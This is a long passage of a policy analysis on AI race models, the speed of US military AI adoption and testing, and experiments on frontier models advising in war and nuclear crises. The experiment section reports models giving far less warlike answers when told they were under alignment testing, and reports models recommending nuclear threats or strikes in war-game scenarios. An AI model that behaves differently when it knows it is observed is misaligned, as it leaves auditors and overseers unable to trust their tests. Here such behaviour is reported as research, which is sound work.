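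Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous, because a state that thinks it is weak may gamble. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States quickly built up its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

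On this reasoning, slow military adoption reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. An armed force that adopts AI slowly but boasts about its AI capabilities could alarm a rival as much as one that adopts AI quickly.

Another of their extensions better represents the danger inside laboratories. In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing developer also trains and tests powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' safety levels affect the risk of disaster, and find that both sides then choose less safety. Each side's precautions hurt only its own chances in the race, while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

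If both sides contribute equally to the danger, the side with the higher score always wins, and neither knows its own or the other's capabilities, the formula gives a risk of about 69 percent at an enmity of 0.9, up from 44 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 25 percent instead of zero. Enmity would have to fall to 0.4 for the risk to reach zero.

### Waiting and falling behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows states to wait, which makes its model the closest to a decision about military adoption. Two states learn about a risky technology over several rounds. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands better, or use the strongest version available. Using the strongest version gives a state a better chance of winning but also makes a disaster for both sides more likely. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge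 can use the technology without that risk.

States in this model learn at the same rate whether they use the technology or wait, but real armed forces learn little from waiting alone.

Making the technology somewhat safer can increase the overall chance of disaster here, because states then use it more recklessly. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always use the strongest version if each use carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may hold back too. Reducing the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent can therefore raise the overall risk. Large enough safety improvements do lower the overall risk, and they start to do so sooner when enmity is high.

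This may also apply to military testing. If testing makes an AI system safer but not safe enough to trust, a force might be tempted to use it where it previously relied on people.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. If enmity is high and the state that is behind trails by only a little, it cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. If enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning, it waits. They doubt that Britain would take such risks to catch up with an American weapon, but think that Russia might. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that competitors take more risks when they are behind.

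*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that delay by only one country is riskier than the simpler model implies, because its findings support the worry that a force left just behind a hostile rival will later rush.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause. Its "winner's advantage" runs from 0 to 1 and partly reflects how quickly winning the race brings a military advantage. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

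The formulas give each state a threshold for how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is in its interest. Suppose the winner takes everything and two equally capable states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Each will keep to a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the threshold falls to about 0.8. The threshold for pausing while the rival races is much higher, about 8.9 in the first case and 5.9 in the second.

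Slow adoption could therefore make a joint pause easier to keep, but it would rarely persuade a state to pause alone. The winner's advantage also depends on hostility and on the benefits that spread to the loser, so military speed accounts for only part of it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

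### Losing, fighting and losing control

All these models require a judgment about how much a state would lose if its rival won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses this without a formal model. It argues that a country that races to build superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI.

The harm from losing an AI race depends on whether the winner could turn its lead into a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, for instance with a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others think spies would quickly erode any lead. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics who say that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. If the sceptics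 are right, slow armed forces are one reason losing would do less harm than many people fear.

Slow military adoption of AI gives leaders more time to think in a crisis, but it may not stop a state from attacking a rival to keep it from becoming too strong, as states have done before. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over research that looks harmless, but think an attack more likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Slow adoption by that country's armed forces might calm its rival, unless the rival expected superintelligence to make the delay irrelevant.

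Slow adoption can reduce the risk of losing control only by making governments and developers less afraid of losing the race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the race models, those officials would have an enmity close to 1.

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, rapid and highly publicized adoption of AI by the US armed forces could raise China's enmity, which might otherwise stay fairly low.

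They recommend that countries share solutions to misalignment, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help whoever won the race, although work by Stafford and colleagues suggests that partial solutions could encourage some states to take more risks.

### More players, more prizes and no finish line

Race models usually have a few players, one prize and a clear end. AI development fits none of these well.

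A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence. Most have no chance of leading, but even a handful of serious competitors makes the race harder to calm. In the formula s = μ/(ne), doubling the number of teams cancels the benefit of halving their enmity. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. This happens only when capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

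Companies also compete for customers, investors and staff. Suppose a company has an enmity of 0.9, of which 0.6 comes from lost business and 0.3 from fear of a rival's military power. If slow adoption removed the whole military part, the risk of disaster would still be 17 percent in the simple two-team model and 67 percent in the five-team model. The real proportions are unknown and depend on how much military demand matters to the laboratories. The models also treat each side as one actor, while in the United States a company chooses the safety level and the government worries about losing a war.

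The race may also continue after one side succeeds. Roussel and colleagues end their model at that point, but acknowledge that the loser could go on to build its own superintelligence and create a further risk. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms choose when to stop. They earn profits throughout the race, and every advance at the frontier adds to a danger that they all share. If the danger is high compared with the profits, each firm would like to stop, but only if its rivals do. When firms cannot see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Slow military adoption does little to help here, because companies still cannot see clearly whether their competitors have stopped training.

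### Adding up ten years of danger

Race models also leave out battlefield accidents and inadvertent escalation, which delay reduces directly. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how these dangers might combine with those in the laboratory. Suppose that development carries a risk of 2 percent a year for ten years, and that military use adds 1 percent a year after armed forces adopt the technology at the end of year 2. Ten years of development risk and eight years of military risk add up to 20 + 8 = 28 percentage points.

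| Case | Development-stage danger | Military-use danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption at the end of year 2 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Adoption at the end of year 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Adoption at the end of year 5, then rushed at 2% a year | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Adoption at the end of year 5, with laboratory danger down to 1.5% a year | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Adoption at the end of year 5, with laboratory danger up to 2.3% a year | 23 | 5 | 28 |

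Three years of delay reduce the total by 3 points if nothing else changes. Rushed adoption afterward more than cancels this benefit, and delay no longer reduces the total once the later military danger exceeds 1.6 percent a year. The last two rows show how much the result depends on the race. If delay makes the laboratories race even slightly less, it reduces the total much more than preventing military accidents alone does. If it leads a worried government to push them harder, an increase of just 0.3 points a year in laboratory danger cancels the whole benefit.

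Adding the risks is only approximate, because it counts a decade twice if both kinds of disaster happen in it. Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding disaster and subtracting the result from one gives a ten-year risk of about 25 percent for early adoption, 22 percent for delay and 26 percent for delay followed by a rush. The order stays the same.

Addition also weights all harms equally, although a mistaken air strike and the loss of control over a powerful AI are very different. If a development-stage disaster did ten times as much harm as a military one, the first three totals would be 208, 205 and 210, and the date of military adoption would make very little difference to the total.

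## How slow adoption is, and which delays protect anyone

The calculation above used a single date for military adoption, but US forces adopt drones, command software and office chatbots at very different speeds. Slower adoption makes people safer when testers use the time to find faults in a weapon, but not when a finished weapon is waiting for funding.

### Years for drones, months for chatbots

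The table compares six American systems. Steckler collected the dates for the four weapons. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) gives the time for CJADC2, the programme to connect sensors and commanders across the services. The figure for GenAI.mil comes from ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*.

| System | Clock starts | Milestone | Time |
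|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD, a missile defence system | Contract, 1992 | First units in the field, 2008 | 16 years |
| MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter | Contract, 2012 | Clearance for operations, 2019 | 7 years |
| Replicator, a mass purchase of drones | Launch, 2023 | Hundreds delivered by August 2025; the promise was thousands | 2 years |
| LUCAS, a cheap attack drone | Contract, summer 2025 | Use in combat | Under 1 year |
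| CJADC2, command software | Start of the push to field it | First usable version | 18 months |
| GenAI.mil, chatbots for all staff | Launch, December 2025 | 1.5 million users, June 2026 | 6 months |

The milestones differ. A clerk who has tried a chatbot counts as a user of GenAI.mil, while the Navy had to satisfy its safety assessors before Fire Scout could fly a mission. Even so, the gap between hardware and software is too large for the choice of milestone to explain.

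Fire Scout began as an urgent request in 2011. The Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract the next year, and the helicopter first flew in 2013. Development and safety assessments took another six years. A series of accidents in 2020 then grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire the aircraft. The long assessment did not make it safe, though it may have caught faults that would have caused more accidents.

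Some weapons seem to be adopted slowly because they do not work yet. Testing delayed THAAD less than it appears to have. The tests began in 1995 and produced years of failures, which the manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed on rushed development and poor quality control when it reported to Congress.

Replicator was late for other reasons. The Biden administration launched it to supply "multiple thousands" of drones, cheap enough to lose in battle, within 18 to 24 months. Most of those that arrived were Switchblades costing about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy had held it back. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it relied on money from the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the military branches chose the aircraft, and separate offices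 managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition.

Nobody was looking for faults during the delay. Limited early testing had left the Switchblade unprepared for jamming as heavy as Ukraine's, and it performed poorly there. Units also received the drones without guidance on how to fight with them. The programme was both slow and under-tested, so its slowness offered little protection.

The LUCAS drone shows that American military hardware does not have to take years to field. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and US forces were using the drone in combat against Iran less than a year later. The company had a head start because it copied Iran's Shahed drone, a design already proven in war.

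Staff can start using software the day they get a login. About 80,000 people used GenAI.mil in December 2025, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research, said he used AI to draft a report to Congress in five hours that would have taken staff 200. Congress demanded about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so officials have an obvious reason to draft them with AI. Much of the time saved was probably clerical. But an official who compiles figures by hand may notice a discrepancy that someone reading the finished draft might miss.

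CJADC2 is a better example of serious adoption. Officers worked directly with engineers and senior leaders, and the software reached commands around the world six months after its first usable version. Plumb ran the office that led this work, so she had a stake in its reputation. Still, going from widespread criticism to global use in two years is fast for any large organization.

Frontier models therefore face the least resistance in staff work and command software, as Horowitz's theory predicts. The hope that slow procurement will keep them out of military decisions rests mostly on the record of hardware such as drones, missiles and helicopters.

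### The orders of 2026

The American government has set out to shorten the delay further. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." He did not define alignment or set a limit on how imperfect it could be. If he used the word as AI laboratories do, he was accepting models that might pursue aims nobody intended. He may have meant something looser, such as systems that fit their tasks poorly.

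Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This "30-day rule" is a primary criterion for future model purchases. It limits the time the armed forces have to look for faults themselves. Because the 30 days start at release, the rule does not directly shorten the laboratory's own testing, and it does not affect what the laboratory does with the model internally before then.

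A month might be enough to repeat a standard set of checks on a chatbot that drafts memos, but rare errors in dangerous work take longer to find. If a model makes a grave mistake once in every 1,000 targeting recommendations, testers need about 3,000 realistic cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. At 100 cases a day, they would spend the whole month on one task, with no time to find the cause or check the repair. By then, the supplier might have released another version.

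Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon used to test a system once and then use it for years, which no longer works because generative models do many tasks and keep changing. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the wide range suggests that a good result on one task does not reliably predict performance on the next.

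The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes "test and evaluation and certification" alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing. It therefore puts rules that make a programme office check whether software works in the same category as rules that make it wait for a contract specialist.

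Managers can also expect to be judged on speed. For the strategy's seven leading projects, monthly reports focus on how fast teams deploy systems and how fast those systems work. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects the mission. None of these measures counts errors directly, although a serious failure would presumably reduce the effect on the mission. A team that quickly gave a flawed model to thousands of enthusiastic users could score well for some time.

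Orders to hurry do not always produce results. The seven projects include Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles, and Open Arsenal, which aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each was to give its intended users a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. GenAI.mil, another of the seven, was already in wide use by then, so the criticism is hard to apply to all seven. The department reviews progress privately each month and may know more than it has announced.

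In June, President Trump also made fast AI adoption a policy for the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum and set out four principles: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption principle requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay". The assurance principle requires them to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The new memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment.

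Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump named no office to carry out the assurance work and directed no money to it. The objection is only partly fair, because the memorandum gives the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and calls for a test range if Congress provides funds. But it gives nobody the continuing job of applying those methods to each new model. The Pentagon also imposed the 30-day rule in January, almost nine months before the standard test methods were due on 3 October.

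Trump also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, or by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," wording that Steckler calls loose by design. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by late October. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and that the definitions need updating. The old text still applies until the Pentagon publishes the update, so this delay keeps a safeguard in place.

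### What happens during the wait

A delay improves safety only if someone could learn something during it that would lead them to stop or change the system. Testing, legal review and human approval all meet that standard, though they take very different amounts of time.

Human approval is often the shortest delay. Steckler writes that pilots report waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. People can die during an hour's wait, which is why crews may return fire in self-defence without going through the usual procedure. Removing human approval would speed up each attack but do almost nothing to speed up adoption, because the need for a commander to approve strikes isn't why a military waits seven years for a drone.

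Legal review can also be quick. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, calls for lawyers to finish most reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. It bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk, and lets officials rely on test data from earlier approvals. Much of this shortens the wait without removing the check, because a second review of an identical system seldom finds anything new.

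The same approach would be harder to apply to frontier models. A supplier may replace the model inside a product every few months, so the memorandum's exception for a "material change" would come up repeatedly. Officials must also justify refusals in writing and treat delay as an operational risk, which makes approval the easier choice for a busy officer.

A rule for programmers is closer to what AI needs. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon software teams have had to treat AI-written code as unverified since 8 September 2026. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Developers lose some of the time AI saves them, but they can catch a bad change before it runs or trace it later if they miss it.

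Testing is the slow stage of adoption. It accounts for about 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, according to RAND research that Steckler cites. Testers must also find ranges, crews and realistic opponents. Cheap drones need much less testing than fighter jets, since a unit can discard a bad one. Software could be cheaper to test than either, but only if testers have access to the data and to the people who will use the software.

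Nobody learns anything about safety from other delays. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk drone and spend the money on an aircraft better suited to electronic warfare, but congressional committees have repeatedly blocked it. The 2025 government shutdown held up money for defence contracts. The Army spent years trying to pair helicopters with an ageing drone, and continued the programme even though some units left the drones at home when they went to war. The Army's culture slowed adoption and then kept it from realising sooner that it had adopted the wrong thing.

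Some friction falls between these groups. The United States limits Chinese components in its weapons, and one manufacturer told reporters that this makes drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build. The limit slows production but also protects the supply chain from a likely enemy. The Pentagon has abolished its formal process for deciding what equipment the forces need. The process was notoriously slow, but companies learned from it what to build, and without some replacement, buyers may not ask what a system is for. Congressional committees care mostly about money. One asked Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan for a line-by-line account of his AI budget when he ran the Pentagon's first AI centre. A committee that makes such a request may also find out that nobody has planned for testing.

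So a reformer who wanted speed without extra danger would start with budgets, contracts and duplicated paperwork, roughly as Steckler recommends. The American record since 2025 is mixed because the Pentagon has reduced both these delays and the ones that protect people, and has made deep cuts to the staff who do the checking.

### Who is left to check

In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Two former heads of testing warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most." The law still requires field tests of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. But with about a quarter of its staff, the office must test less, test more slowly or rely more on what the services and manufacturers report.

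The Pentagon also cut about 78,000 posts from its wider civilian workforce in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' account of a government audit, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Such losses can slow both useful and useless procedures, since contract specialists and test engineers are both hard to replace.

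The best evidence on AI comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In 2022 the department set itself 64 tasks, such as building tools and processes to apply its ethical principles throughout the life of an AI system. Military Times reported that 29 were unfinished as of April 2026. The division that leads the work had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February.

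The department's working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said that other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organizing meetings. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration would have helped solve. The council has since met again but has no charter.

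GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, out of 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, most had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the Responsible AI principles. The less reassuring answers appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*:

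- Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations.
- Four said that the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The answer about monitoring matters most for frontier models. If a supplier replaces a model every few months, a test before deployment cannot show how the next version will behave, and continuous monitoring may be the only way to notice changes in behavior. A reported risk can be a good sign, because it suggests the team looked for risks.

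Ten projects are too few to show what is normal across all 378. GAO chose them, the officials were describing their own work, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memorandum, which is not binding in the way a department instruction is, so a project can depart from them without breaking a rule. The survey does show that some teams build military AI without knowing who will monitor it afterwards.

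The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. It is more telling that CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganized under the department's research chief.

These problems predate Hegseth. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, had earlier found the CDAO overdue with both its AI policy and its plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy, which left people unsure who was responsible for what. In an older audit, GAO asked the department to define which jobs make up its AI workforce, and the department estimated that it would finish by the end of March 2027. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies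 to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases. A military that does not do this can buy AI for years without learning from it.

These shortages came as the work grew. On 1 May 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon went from one frontier AI supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon did not add evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match. Having several suppliers lets it check one model against another, but it needs staff to do that. In September, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, told officials they were worried that the push to adopt AI was taking priority over governing it.

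Military testers could in principle also help with dangers inside the laboratories by finding faults in a model and telling the developer, but they would usually be late because they start only after release.

### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has cut delays more than any other force for which there are good figures. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, and now takes as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier described the attitude to failures at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

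That works because the drones are cheap, a human pilot usually flies them, and feedback from the front line comes quickly. A drone that loses its signal wastes a few hundred dollars, but a fault in software that ranks targets for a whole army might go unnoticed for months, and an officer cannot always tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

Ukraine is also more cautious about autonomy than its approval times suggest. AI guidance that steers a drone through the last part of its flight costs as little as $300, and a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Yet every system still needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. New pilots need about three months to become even minimally effective, so a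 unit may be unable to use a drone well soon after its two-week approval.

More complicated equipment took Ukraine much longer to adopt, even with its survival at stake. The United States agreed in May 2023 to the transfer of F-16 fighter jets, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months, and had crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. Its commanders also resisted small first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. This partly cultural delay protected nobody and gave Russia an early advantage.

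The evidence on China is much weaker. Plumb and Horowitz write that the Chinese military's adoption is accelerating, and point to subsidies for Chinese companies, theft of intellectual property and access to American chips. These are good reasons to expect China to have capable AI, but they do not show how many Chinese units rely on it, how long approval takes or what testing involves. Trump's memorandum asserts that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight but offers no figures.

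China does have a clear advantage in hardware. Its companies supply about 90 percent of the American commercial drone market and more than 80 percent of the world market, along with batteries and other parts that American manufacturers find hard to replace. In a war, Chinese forces would not face the component shortage that Steckler expects to hold the United States back. China is also reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", such as corrupting an enemy's data or exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. An American force that rushed untested AI into service would be easier for those soldiers to attack.

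Ding distinguishes between inventing a technology and spreading it. A large drone industry and strong laboratories make fast adoption possible, but armed forces with both can still be slow to change how they fight. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that the United States must hurry because China is hurrying. For now, that claim rests on better evidence about Chinese factories than about Chinese military units.

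### The case for speed

Plumb and Horowitz argue that the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly and still use it responsibly. They want the department to stop treating AI as a research project, and argue that its rules on human oversight and accountability already guard against catastrophic failures. They say it often fails to move beyond promising trials because of worries that those rules already address. They wrote in August 2025, before the 30-day rule and the October audit, and their argument depends on the department having people to carry out those oversight and accountability rules.

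The audit also supports Kane and Chaudhry's argument that testing helps adoption. The Pentagon created its Responsible AI policy to speed up adoption, on the theory that people use systems they trust. If testing finds a model's typical errors, officers can learn when to rely on it. Without testing, Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to distrust the model and work around it, so cutting the tests could slow the only kind of adoption that improves how a force fights. An unfilled post in the Responsible AI division may therefore slow adoption as well as reduce safety.

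Delaying adoption in peacetime also creates risks in wartime. New doctrine, training and supply chains take years, and Steckler warns that a major war might not allow time for them. A government that has put off these changes may then give troops whatever is available. The US Army, for example, issued soldiers untested body armour in the early 2000s. The equivalent with AI would be giving a frontier model authority in air defence or targeting during the first weeks of a war, when the officers using it had never seen it fail.

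This is a strong argument for starting early but a weak one for the 30-day rule, which requires haste after every model release, even in peacetime. A force that wanted to be ready would use peacetime to try models in exercises and low-risk work, let officers see the models' mistakes, and keep a tested older version in service while it examined the new one. These steps would bring AI into the armed forces sooner than waiting for a finished product, though keeping the older version in service would break the 30-day rule fairly often.

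The Pentagon is also trying to speed up the adoption of hardware. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to create a separate command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army has already said it wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028. A Senate bill would give a similar command authority over its own operational testing, so the organization that most wants the systems would also judge whether they are ready.

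The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, seem aware of the danger. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that expansion would depend on results in competitions, exercises and combat. They gave no date for the start of operational testing.

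## Experiments on AI advice in crises and targeting

Armed forces can use experiments to learn how an AI adviser fails before they rely on it in a war. In most published studies, researchers ask a frontier language model to lead or advise a state in an imaginary crisis. In other studies, they record whether people follow a machine's advice.

The models researchers tested in 2026 often threatened nuclear strikes but seldom chose them unless the exercise rewarded using them. Their answers also changed with details that should not affect a decision about war, such as the language the model reasoned in.

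### Willingness to start a war

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to act as a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. Each prompt gave high or low forecasts for the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated each of the 32 possible combinations ten times, from 0 (definitely do not start the war) to 100 (definitely start it). The average answer was 20.7. For 17 of the 20 models, the probability of success affected the answer more than any other forecast, including civilian victims.

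Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to go to war. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Civilian victims became the most influential forecast for 12 models, but mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. Overall, the relative weight they gave to civilian victims barely changed.

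An armed force that delayed adoption to test a model could therefore be misled, because a model that seems peaceful in an announced safety test might give more warlike advice to a planning staff, whose questions would not mention human values. The experiment does not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, since the extra sentence may only have indicated which considerations mattered to the questioner. That sentence was also unusually blunt. Chupilkin recommends that auditors compare open tests with less obvious ones.

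An average of 20.7 is hard to interpret by itself, because Chupilkin did not ask any people the same questions.

### Nuclear threats

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. In 76 of their 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model recommends no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They put each of nine real states in that position. They asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

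Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent.

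The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. DeepSeek's model did so on 42 percent. Two staff officers who typed the same question into the same software could therefore take very different recommendations to their commander without knowing it.

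The models' advice depended heavily on which state they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, significantly increasing the share of nuclear choices for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

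Restraint in a crisis did not predict a model's view of arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real staff would consider, such as private messages or talks with allies. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers. Across all four subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to options already on the list, often with conditions attached. No human experts answered the questions, so the results can be used to compare models but not to judge whether 8 percent is too high.

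Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even so, Jensen and colleagues warn that AI tools which suggest threats so readily could make threats seem more normal.

### How the exercise changes the answer

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presents a board game in which a nuclear strike always wins. Two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model plays Alpha in the last of ten rounds, after a fixed history of rising tension. A strike destroys Beta with no risk of retaliation. The prompt states that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians.

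When the game was in English, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched every time, even when Alpha was certain to win without a strike. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when Alpha was losing, but never when Alpha was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when Alpha was already winning, but never in that situation when Touchent gave it the same game in Japanese.

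Touchent also told Sonnet which language to reason in, while keeping the prompt in English and Alpha ahead. Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, though the models' training data are not available to check this. Other languages did not reliably produce restraint. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was ahead, but launched every time in French and Portuguese. Allies who consulted the same model in their own languages might therefore get different advice.

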